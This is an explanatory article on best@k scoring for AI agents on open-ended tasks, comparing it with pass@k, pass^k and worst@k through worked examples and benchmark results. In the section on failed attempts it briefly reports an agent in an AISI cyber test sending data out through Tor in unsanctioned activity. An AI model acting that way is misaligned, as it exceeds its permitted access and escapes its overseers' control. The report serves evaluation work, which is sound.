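# Best@k scoring for open-ended agent tasks: measuring the best result of repeated attempts

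## What repeated attempts and graded scores are

Best@k is the expected score of an AI agent on a task when it makes k attempts and only the best one counts. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An attempt (also called a run or trial) is one complete try at the task, started afresh, without access to the other attempts. Best@k suits tasks whose results can be better or worse, such as making a program faster, where a pass-or-fail score would lose most of the information.

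*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6 across all attempts and 68.3 when only its best attempt at each task was counted. The 13.7-point gap is due entirely to differences between the model's attempts at the same task.

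### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This sampling alone makes attempts differ. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer-service conversations in which a second language model played the customer. The instructions and database stayed the same across trials, but the agents still succeeded on some and failed on others.

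A setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, yet results still vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, both at the usual temperatures and at 0, and collected 60,000 attempts. The share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best runs, and temperature 0 did not narrow the spread. They attribute the remaining variation to the system that runs the model, including rounding in its arithmetic, the splitting of calculations across processors and the way the server groups requests into batches. The tools an agent calls can add more variation, for instance through timing.

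Small differences grow because everything a model writes depends on what it has already written. For one model in that study, two runs typically diverged at the fifth token at normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, on a task from the web framework Django, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens in both runs and then worded its next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the task. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) looks for the same kind of divergence in a working company system that retrieves documents before it answers. Across 739 questions with ten runs each, the paper traces most of the divergence to the step where the system plans what to retrieve.

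These swings are large on single tasks but mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on optimizing whole applications, the same agent's score on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. Its score over all tasks varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points (standard deviation) across three rounds, and the ranking of the agents hardly changed. Best@k takes the best attempt at each task before averaging over tasks, so the large swings on single tasks affect its score.

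All of this assumes that the attempts are separate. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate business software through a browser, and it restores the software to a fixed starting state before every run. Otherwise, an agent could find records left by an earlier attempt.

### What makes a task open-ended

The τ-bench tasks are closed, because Yao and colleagues revised each customer's instructions until only one final state of the database could be correct. A trial scores 1 if the agent reaches that state and gives the customer the necessary information, and 0 otherwise.

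An open-ended task has no single right answer, and its results can be better or worse. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition for computer science problems. The best possible solution must be unknown or out of practical reach, but a program must be able to score the quality of any proposed solution, and the problem must allow new test cases to be generated. One of the problems asks for a program that packs a set of block shapes into the smallest possible grid. A human expert's packing filled 87% of the grid, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5 filled 47%. Both packings were valid, so a pass-or-fail test for validity would have given them the same result.

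Whether a task is open-ended depends more on its goal and scoring than on its subject matter. Mang and colleagues adapted 107 of their problems from programming contests and similar sources, where most problems have one optimal answer. They made them open-ended by changing the objective and adding partial scores. *FrontierSmith* (2026) describes a system that automates this kind of conversion.

A task with no known best answer also has no obvious stopping point. Cole and colleagues set no pass mark on their tasks and allow between 4 and 18 hours for each, so the agent has to judge whether another hour of work is worthwhile.

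### How a result becomes a number

The grader, which assigns the score, can be a program, a simulation, a language model or a person. In the packing problem, it is a program that runs the agent's code, checks that no shapes overlap or stick out of the grid, and computes the share of the grid they cover. An invalid packing scores zero.

Some results have to be scored by simulation. In one OWE-Bench task, the agent designs an electric aircraft, and a simulator flies the design through 34 hidden test flights with varied wind and build conditions. The score is then normalized so that 0 is the baseline, a reference result such as the starting design, and 1 is the ceiling, an estimate of what is attainable. The fourteen models made 112 attempts at this task in total, and one attempt reached the ceiling.

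When no program can measure quality directly, evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a language model looks through the full record of the agent's actions and screenshots and judges each criterion separately as met or not met. The weights for a task add up to 1, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. For example, if a task had three criteria weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an agent that missed only the second would score 0.7.

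A rubric can also use a graded scale. The judge in *K-Bench* (2026), which covers scientific requests from real users, scores each dimension in whole numbers from 0 to 10, with written descriptions for 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10. An 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

Giving partial credit can produce a very different result from counting only completed tasks. Shi and colleagues divide each task into weighted checkpoints. Programs check some of these against database records or text rules, and a language model judges the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9 out of 100 on this partial score but completed only 3.8% of the tasks in full. A task with partial credit isn't necessarily open-ended, because it can still have a single correct end state.

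### Five attempts and four measures

Suppose an agent attempts one task five times, and the grader scores the attempts 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.42, the highest score is 0.90 and the lowest is 0.10. With a pass mark of 0.5, two of the five attempts pass. No attempt scored within 0.1 of the mean, although the mean is a fair summary of the set.

Four measures describe different aspects of what happens over k attempts. The last column covers all five attempts, so k is 5.

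| Measure | Meaning | Question | Five-score example, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| best@k | expected highest score among k independent attempts | How good can it get? | 0.90 |
| pass@k | probability that at least one of k attempts passes | Does it ever pass? | 1 |
| pass^k ("pass hat k") | probability that all k attempts pass | Does it always pass? | 0 |
| worst@k | expected lowest score among k independent attempts | How bad can it get? | 0.10 |

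"Expected" is used here in its statistical sense. If we made k attempts, recorded the highest score, and repeated this many times, best@k would be the average of the recorded scores. The highest score from any single set of k attempts may be above or below that average.

At k = 1, the only attempt is both the best and the worst, so best@1 and worst@1 both equal the mean score, 0.42, while pass@1 and pass^1 both equal the share of passes, 0.40. As k grows, best@k and pass@k rise or stay level, and worst@k and pass^k fall or stay level.

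With graded scores, someone has to choose a pass mark for the two pass measures. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets it at 0.75. A task counts towards pass@k if the highest of its k scores reaches the mark, and towards pass^k if the lowest does. The choice of mark affects the result. In the five-score example, three attempts would pass at 0.25 and none at 0.95.

The measures can differ widely for the same agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 trials on each of 507 business-software tasks. The model Kimi-K3 passed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model tested, but only 17.60% all 20 times.

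Worst@k is less common. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) uses it to gauge the risk of very poor answers. The model answers each of 60 clinical cases ten times, and worst@k averages the lowest of k scores drawn from each case's ten. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which models build their own agents, reports an expected minimum over three separate builds as "mean minimum score" (MMS@3).

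### Where the measures come from

Pass@k became standard through code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credits the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019), who generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the tests. Chen and colleagues applied the measure to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

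The expected maximum of graded scores had already appeared in work on hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that researchers fix before they train a model. Researchers commonly try many settings and report only the best result, which favours whoever can run the most trials. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work* that researchers instead report the expected best score for each number of trials. They ran 50 trials each for two methods of classifying the sentiment of a text. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected best score for up to 10 trials, and a neural network had the higher one beyond that. The ranking of two agents on best@k can also depend on the number of attempts.

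Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 for customer service, because a company that handles the same request many times needs the right outcome every time.

### Attempts run and attempts assumed

Reports often confuse the number of attempts actually run, n, with the number that the reported figure assumes, k. In the five-score example, n is 5 and k can be anything from 1 to 5. Best@2 is the expected score of the better of two attempts. Averaging the higher score from each of the ten possible pairs gives an estimate, and a short formula gives the same estimate directly. It must lie between the mean score, 0.42, and the highest, 0.90.

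Running more than k attempts makes the estimate steadier. Chen and colleagues generated 200 samples per problem and reported results only for k up to 100, because an estimate from exactly k samples can vary widely. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that no estimate of pass@k from fewer than k samples can be right on average in every case. Cole and colleagues set both n and k to 8, so their best-of-eight figure is the highest score on each task, averaged over the tasks.

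Papers use different letters for these quantities. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) uses B for the trials run and n for the smaller number of trials assumed, so its n corresponds to k here.

### Names for best@k

Best@k has no settled name. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "best@k", and Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, write "BEST@K" and describe it as the agent's ceiling under k independent runs. "Ceiling" overstates it, since they made three runs per task and a fourth could score higher than all of them. Walder and Karkhanis use a form of "max@k", as do Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, who call it a continuous generalization of pass@k. *WideSearch* (2025) uses "Max@N", and Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood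 Reinforcement Learning*, use "Best-of-k". Another variant is "Score@k".

Similar labels can also refer to other measures. The "Score@1" in *Accelerate Bench* comes from one run per task, so there is no maximum to take. In *InfraBench* (2026), "Best-of-N@τ" is the share of tasks whose best attempt out of three reaches a threshold τ, which is similar to pass@k.

"Best-of-N" causes the most confusion because it also names a way of producing answers. Bagirov and colleagues describe a procedure in which a model generates N solutions, and a verifier (such as a set of tests) or a reward model (a second model that scores answers) picks the one to return. A product can run this procedure while its users wait, whereas an evaluator calculates best@k after grading. The procedure's average result equals best@k only if the picker always finds an attempt that the final grader would also rate highest, and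 users seldom have a picker that good. A "best-of-8" score in a paper could mean either, and readers can tell which by checking what score was used to choose the attempt.

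## How best@k differs from pass@k

Unlike pass@k, best@k does not depend on a pass mark. On a scale from 0 to 1, best@k is the average of pass@k over every possible pass mark. Most of the practical differences between them follow from this, including how changing the scale or adding attempts affects each one.

### Best@k as the area under pass@k

In the five-score example, one attempt scored 0.60. It would pass at any mark from 0 up to 0.60 and fail at any higher one, so the range of marks it passes is 0.60 long. Any score between 0 and 1 works the same way. Ramasubramanian and colleagues build their account of graded scores on this idea, treating each threshold as a separate pass-or-fail event. They use the term tail probability for the chance that a single attempt scores above a threshold t, written here as p(t). Four steps lead from the tail probability to best@k:

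1. One attempt fails at mark t with probability 1 − p(t).
2. All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p(t))ᵏ.
3. The highest of the k scores passes if at least one attempt does, which has probability 1 − (1 − p(t))ᵏ. This is pass@k at mark t.
4. The highest score equals the length of the range of marks it passes. Its expected value is therefore pass@k added up over all marks from 0 to 1.

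As a formula:

best@k = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − p(t))ᵏ] dt

Best@k is the area under the curve of pass@k plotted against the pass mark. At k = 1, this area is the mean score.

The five scores (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90) give a quick check of the estimate for k = 3, which treats the ten ways to choose three of the five attempts as equally likely.

| Pass mark | Sets of three with at least one pass | pass@3 | Area |
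|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| 0.90 to 1 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

The areas add up to 0.75. Averaging the highest score from each set gives the same answer, since that score is 0.90 in six of the sets, 0.60 in three and 0.30 in one.

Best@k and pass@k are equal when every attempt scores either 0 or 1. Pass@k is then the same for any pass mark between 0 and 1, so the curve is flat and the area under it (best@k) equals its height (pass@k). *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains models to shorten mathematical proofs, describes pass@k as a special case of the expected maximum. If the five attempts are rescored as passes or failures with a pass mark of 0.5, their scores become 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and best@3 and pass@3 are both 0.9.

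The relation also holds for a whole benchmark, since both measures average over tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give enough figures in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* to sketch the curve for k = 1. They ran 17 models once on each of 46 long command-line tasks, and a program graded each run from 0 to 1 on weighted subtasks. Of the 782 runs, 69.2% scored at least 0.05, 28.5% at least 0.5 and 6.4% at least 0.95. A pass rate is the height of this curve at one threshold, and the mean score is the area under it.

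### What a pass mark hides

A single pass mark doesn't show how far each attempt fell below or rose above it. In the runs by Li and colleagues, 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, while 50 reached the pass mark of 0.95. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks at that mark, although its best run scored 0.94 and four others were also near misses. When the mark was a perfect 1.0, ten of the 17 models tied at zero passes.

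An agent that narrowly fails every attempt has a pass@k of 0, however many attempts it makes. In one task from *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work inside a code editor, three leading models each passed 91.7% of the tests in each of five attempts, so their pass@5 was 0. Their best@5, scored by the share of tests passed, would have been 0.917.

Failures can also differ systematically between agents. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks on research work, finds that runs that scored 0 on pass-or-fail grading passed 52% to 66% of their test cases on average, depending on the agent. The failed runs of the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, were near the top of that range. The value of this partial success depends on how the output is used. *IDE-Bench* attributes many near misses to output-format details, which a developer might fix in a minute but which could break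 a program that reads the output.

Differences above the passing threshold can be just as large. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The tests for these tasks measure a quantity such as running time, compare it with a threshold and then discard it. The researchers changed the tests only to print the quantity. On one task, which asks for a faster portfolio calculation, three models passed in every run, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times and the other two had 1.3 times.

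Raising the mark does not solve this, because a higher mark hides differences among weaker models instead. Dong and colleagues also rescored published results from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimization contests. The official graded score split the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. With a pass mark at the median human contestant, all ten tied. A mark at the level of the contest winner split the ten best newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task. Six marks per task separated the newer models into three groups again. Dong and colleagues describe a continuous score as the limit of adding ever more marks, which is the area relation in reverse.

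A training experiment shows the same loss of information. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a model to draw a box around the object in a photograph, and scored each box from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. They trained one version on this graded score and two others on a pass/fail score, with a pass threshold of 0.5 for one and 0.75 for the other. All three drew boxes with an overlap above 0.5 on about 78% of images. The version trained on the graded score exceeded 0.9 on 39% of images, compared with 24% for the version with the 0.75 threshold and 2% for the version with the 0.5 threshold.

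Graded scores don't always separate agents better, though. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, Dong and colleagues found that a pass mark split the top ten into four groups, while their graded score split them into three. A few extreme results on the competitions' own scales had made the agents harder to tell apart. On SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up software, the official graded score is a harmonic mean, which failed tasks dominate. It could not separate the seven models at all, whereas a pass mark at the expert's speedup split the same runs into four groups.

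### What a pass mark adds

A pass mark makes a score easy to interpret because it defines what counts as good enough. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), an attempt in GSO, another benchmark for speeding up software, succeeds if the program is still correct and at least as fast as the reference solution. A GSO score of 30% therefore means that the agent matched or beat the reference on 30% of the tasks.

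Unlike pass@k, best@k does not measure how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. For example, if a result must score at least 0.80 to be usable, a best@3 of 0.75 does not show whether any attempt was usable. An agent that scores 0.75 on every attempt has this best@3 and never produces a usable result. An agent that scores 1 on 37% of its attempts and 0 on the rest has the same best@3, but it produces a perfect result in three out of four sets of three attempts. With a threshold of 0.80, pass@3 is 0 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second.

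A benchmark can report both kinds of figure. *Accelerate Bench* gives the average share of running time saved and the share of tasks on which an agent's program is correct and at least 1.25 or 2 times as fast as the original. Claude Sonnet 5.5 met the 1.25-times threshold on all 32 tasks and the 2-times threshold on 71.9% of them. Someone who needs programs to run twice as fast can use the 71.9% figure directly.

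*Claw-Eval* tests how much its pass mark of 0.75 affects the ranking of models by recalculating pass^3 (all three attempts pass) at other marks. The ranking stayed close to the original for marks between 0.70 and 0.80, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. At 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74. If a benchmark's designers cannot justify choosing 0.75 over 0.70, results at several marks are more informative than results at one.

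### How the spacing of the scale changes best@k

Best@k averages scores, so the scale must get the distances between results right as well as their order. Suppose agent A always scores 0.50, and agent B is equally likely to score 0.04 or 0.68. In two attempts, B scores 0.04 both times with probability 1/4 and 0.68 at least once with probability 3/4. Its best@2 is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.52, which is 0.02 higher than A's.

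Taking the square root of every score keeps all the results in the same order, but A's score becomes 0.707 and B's two scores become 0.200 and 0.825. B's best@2 is then 0.668, so A now leads.

This happens because taking square roots changes the area under each curve. B is less likely than A to pass at marks between 0.04 and 0.50, and more likely at marks between 0.50 and 0.68. Taking square roots of the scores and marks doesn't change these chances, but it widens the range where A is ahead from 0.46 to 0.51 and narrows the range where B is ahead from 0.18 to 0.12.

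Pass@k does not change if the pass mark goes through the same transformation as the scores. At a mark of 0.60, A has a pass@2 of 0 and B has 0.75. On the square-root scale, the mark becomes 0.775 and both figures stay the same. Pass@k still depends on where the mark is, but not on how far the scores fall above or below it.

Choosing a scale therefore means choosing how much each pass mark counts. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that, for their training objective, giving some pass marks more weight than others is equivalent to rescaling the scores. The same is true of best@k. Taking the square root of every score, for example, makes a pass mark near 0.04 count about four times as much as one near 0.68. Moving every task from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale cannot reverse a ranking, because it multiplies all scores equally, but stretching the scale of only one task can, because that task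 then counts for more in the benchmark's average.

The choice of scale can change which model leads. *Accelerate Bench* puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 by share of running time saved (67.4% to 59.4%), but puts Opus ahead by geometric mean speedup (3.94 to 3.83 times). Going from 10 to 100 times as fast raises the time saved only from 90% to 99%, but in a geometric mean it counts as much as going from 1 to 10. The reversal is better evidence about the two scales than about the two models, because each agent had one attempt per task and three of Opus's runs count as failures after its provider's safety system stopped them.

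Some measures have a natural scale. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents design machine-learning algorithms, and some tasks measure the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next token. Perplexity is the exponential of another standard measure of prediction error, so *AI4AI-Bench* takes its logarithm to put all such tasks on a common scale. If guessing at random gives a perplexity of 1,000 and perfect prediction gives 1, a model with a perplexity of 10 has covered 99% of the distance on the raw scale but only 67% on the logarithmic one.

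Averaging over tasks can make the problem worse. On one ALE-Bench problem, contest scores span four orders of magnitude. Dong and colleagues found that the top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of the total score on a linear scale, but 11% on a logarithmic scale.

### How best@k grows with more attempts

Best@k never falls as k rises, because an extra attempt can't lower the highest score so far. As k rises, the curve of pass@k against the pass mark approaches 1 at every mark the agent has some chance of exceeding and stays at 0 at all the others, so the area under the curve approaches the highest score the agent can reach.

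That limit is not very informative, because a language model usually gives every possible token some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, it could eventually produce an excellent answer to almost any task by chance. It is more useful to measure how quickly best@k rises over a realistic number of attempts.

How quickly best@k rises with more attempts depends on how often single attempts reach high scores. If half of all attempts exceed a mark, three attempts give an 87.5% chance that at least one does. If only one in a hundred does, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance and a hundred give 63%. A small difference in how often two agents produce excellent work can therefore have little effect on best@k over a few attempts but a large effect over many.

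Suppose agent C scores 0.50 on 99% of its attempts and 1 on the remaining 1%, while agent D's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.80.

| k | Agent C, best@k | Agent D, best@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.548 | 0.727 |
| 100 | 0.817 | 0.792 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.799 |

The lead changes twice. C starts ahead because its usual score is higher than D's average. D leads at k = 10 because ten attempts probably include one of D's better results but probably don't include one of C's rare perfect ones. By k = 100, C leads again because it has probably had a perfect result, while D is close to its limit. A comparison at k = 10 alone would not show either change.

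On average, each further attempt adds no more than the one before. In the five-score example, best@k is 0.42, 0.62, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.90 for k = 1 to 5. Going from k to k + 1 attempts adds the area under p(t) × (1 − p(t))ᵏ, which cannot increase with k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) uses the term "expected improvement" for the expected gain of one attempt over the best of the K − 1 others. The gains can shrink very slowly. Agent C's second attempt adds 0.005 on average, and its hundredth still adds 0.002.

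Statisticians have long studied how maxima grow, in a field called extreme-value theory. *The Price of Isolation* (2026), a paper on experiments in online markets, applies this theory to the expected best match among multiple candidates. If the maximum of many draws settles into a stable pattern after suitable rescaling, only three patterns are possible, and the upper tail alone determines which one applies. Agent D's scores, for example, have a hard upper limit of 0.80. The gap between its best@k and that limit is 0.80 / (k + 1), so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the gap.

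The upper tail of a score distribution can look quite regular even when the rest does not. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 completions from each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with a reward model. Most of the distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. If the tail follows such a curve, the expected best score is 1.54 standard deviations above the fitted curve's mean for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore raises the expected best score by less than the one before. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so this pattern has to break down near the top of a 0–1 scale.

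Training can remove the upper tail of a model's scores almost entirely. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small language model to speed up C++ programs, scoring each correct program by its speedup and each incorrect one as 0. Two standard methods, which aim for a high average score, produced models that mostly copied the original program. More than 98% of their answers were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 0.98 and 0.96 times the original speed for the two models. A third method, designed to raise the chance of exceeding any given score, produced a model that made more mistakes, but its best attempt averaged 7.7 times the original speed.

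Optimizing for best@k also favours more risk as k increases. Walder and Karkhanis show this with a toy problem in which the score rises with a number x until x reaches 1 and drops to zero beyond that. The agent chooses a target for x, and random variation moves each attempt above or below it. With one attempt, the best target is well below 1. With more attempts, the best target is higher, because several can overshoot and score zero as long as one lands just below 1.

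## When to use best@k on an open-ended task

Best@k is a good headline figure when people can make several attempts at a task, can tell which one is best and have no use for the others. Speeding up a program fits that description and answering customers doesn't, while much other work fits it partly. The table applies four questions to five kinds of task.

| Task | Does the user keep only the best result? | Are failures harmless and affordable? | Can someone recognize the best? | Does quality vary by degree? |
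|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | Yes | Yes | Yes, by testing and timing it | Yes |
| Designing a molecule | Yes | Usually, on a computer | Only after a measurement | Yes |
| Looking for a better machine-learning method | Yes | Yes, but a run can take over a day | Partly, from tests the agent can see | Yes |
| Handling a refund request | No | No | Seldom in time | Little |
| Sending a payment | No | No | Too late | No |

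A "no" in any of the first three columns means best@k overstates what users will get, so the mean score or a measure of reliability should come first. If the only "no" is in the last column, pass@k gives the same information and is easier to read.

### Does the user keep only the best result?

A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. In early 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 thirty attempts at optimizing a kernel, and the best attempt with the company's standard setup reached a 190× speedup. An engineer who wanted a faster kernel would need only that version and could discard the other 29.

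A company whose agent answers customers can't keep the best of several attempts, because each customer gets only one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats success on a single attempt as a central measure of practical performance, because users want an agent to solve a task without repeated requests.

Best@k suits some research tasks but not others. It is appropriate when an agent is looking for a training method that makes a model more accurate, because only the best method it finds matters. If the agent is estimating how well an existing method works, every attempt is evidence, and keeping the most favourable of eight analyses would bias the estimate.

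### Are failed attempts harmless and affordable?

When an agent designs an aircraft in a simulator, as in OWE-Bench, a crash wastes only some computing time, but when it sends payments, deletes records or writes to customers, every attempt has consequences. Five attempts at one payment may send the money five times. An evaluator can test such an agent safely on a copy of the software, but the agent will get only one try in real use. Best@k on the copy then measures the best of several attempts, although users will have only one result and can't choose among several.

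Data can also leak from test environments. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models on simulated cyberattacks, and for some tests it switches off the developers' safety filters and allows access to the open internet. On 28 July 2026, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff found unsanctioned activity by the agent in one run. Extra attempts make such events more likely for the same reason they raise best@k, since each attempt is another chance for one to occur.

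Using best@k means paying for all k attempts. At the prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), one full run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten attempts would cost about $850 with Opus and $12 with DeepSeek. Time can matter more than money. In *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), six research agents each had three runs at each of 18 machine-learning tasks, and the average run took between 27 and 32 hours, depending on the agent. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. Making k attempts is worthwhile if the user values the gain from best@1 to best@k more than the money and time spent on the k − 1 extra runs.

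### Can someone recognize the best result?

Anyone can check a kernel's output and time it, but checking a molecule may require a laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on capabilities and safety published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a task in which the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, works out what makes a score high and proposes new sequences. The company Dyno Therapeutics, which built the task with Anthropic, then scores the proposals. A user with eight proposals and no such scores would have to measure them before choosing one.

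Plans and advice are harder still to judge. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biology found errors such as quantities that were off by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model usually caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Eight plans would be of limited use to those other users, who couldn't tell which one to follow.

### Does quality vary by degree?

Best@k makes sense when a task has a graded score and every improvement is worth something, as with kernel optimization. Anthropic estimates that a 4× speedup represents about one hour of expert work, 200× about eight hours, and 300× about forty. Pass@k is enough for a task such as issuing a refund, where the result is either correct or incorrect.

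Some tasks have a pass-or-fail goal but measurable progress towards it. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026), citing AISI's paper, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in its best run, 11 in its worst and 15.6 on average. No run finished the attack, so the pass rate would have been zero. Counting steps helps a defender who wants to know how close models are getting. It is less useful for estimating what an attacker would gain, because the valuable data may be out of reach until step 32.

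### Finding out what an agent can reach

Evaluators also use best@k when no user will choose among the attempts. They may only want to know what the agent can produce, in which case the first and third questions matter much less.

*FML-bench* compares six agents by both their average and their best result over three runs. All six used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so differences between them come mainly from how they search for improvements. Each run allowed 100 experiments. The benchmark then took the version that had done best on the tests the agent could see and measured its improvement over a baseline on hidden tests, counting anything below the baseline as 0. The main results give the mean of the three runs, which estimates what one run will deliver. An appendix gives the best of the three, which Zou and colleagues say answers a "capacity / ceiling question".

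| Agent | Mean of 3 | Best of 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.245 | 0.052 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.239 | 0.047 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.235 | 0.057 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.190 | 0.039 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.180 | 0.048 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.149 | 0.017 |

The top four agents rank in the same order on the mean and on the best of three. AIRA and The AI Scientist v1 tie on the mean, but AIRA is clearly ahead on the best of three because its results vary more between runs.

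Rankings change more on single tasks. On 8 of the 18, the agent with the highest mean did not have the best single run. In a task on continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones), Autoresearch had the higher mean (0.375 vs. 0.349), but The AI Scientist v2 had the higher best score (0.727 vs. 0.641). In a task on inferring causes from data, AIDE's best run scored 0.366 and its other two averaged less than 0.01, so a single run would probably score almost nothing. On one fairness task, The AI Scientist v2's mean and best scores were both 0.173, so the extra runs gained nothing.

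Three of the tasks have no natural worst score and use a different scale, so the overall averages need some care. Without those tasks, Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2 have nearly equal means (0.162 and 0.161), and The AI Scientist v2 leads on the best of three (0.209 to 0.201). That lead is small for only three runs per task, and it assumes that someone picks the best run by its hidden test score.

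None of these figures is a true upper limit. If attempts are independent and ties are negligible, each of n + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the next attempt beats the first n is 1/(n + 1). After thirty attempts, the next one has about a 3% chance of setting a new record, and there is a 50% chance that at least one of the next thirty will.

More time can also raise the best result. AISI found that increasing the budget for its simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A better setup can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.6's best kernel speedup rose from 190 times with the standard setup to 427 times with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). The first result was just below the threshold for eight hours of expert work, and the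 second was well above the threshold for forty hours.

### Looking for headroom before training

The gap between the mean score and best@k shows how much better the agent's best attempts are than its average ones. Developers can try to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, to make the agent match its best ones more often. If all attempts at a task score the same, this training has no better attempts to reward, so tasks with a wide gap are a sensible place to look for gains.

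Milletarì and Kundu compare Qwen-3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business-software tasks. The average pass rate rose in all five business areas, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support. Pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which fits the headroom idea. The observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, although many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

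Even so, according to the paper, pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" performance after training. The same must be true of best@k, because the two are equal when every score is 0 or 1, so any general guarantee about best@k would also apply to pass@k.

This is because both measures describe how the agent behaves now, and training changes that behaviour. The trained agent can score below the earlier best@k if training removes the upper tail of the scores, as in the C++ experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues. It can also score above it. An agent that scores 0.50 on every attempt has a best@k of 0.50 for any k and no visible headroom, but training on examples of a technique it has never tried might raise its score to 0.80. Best@k can therefore help a developer decide where to try training first, but it can't predict the score after training.

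### Watching for a dangerous capability

Someone who wants to misuse a model can often retry until an attempt works, so an average score can understate the danger. Evaluators therefore have good reason to look at the best result.

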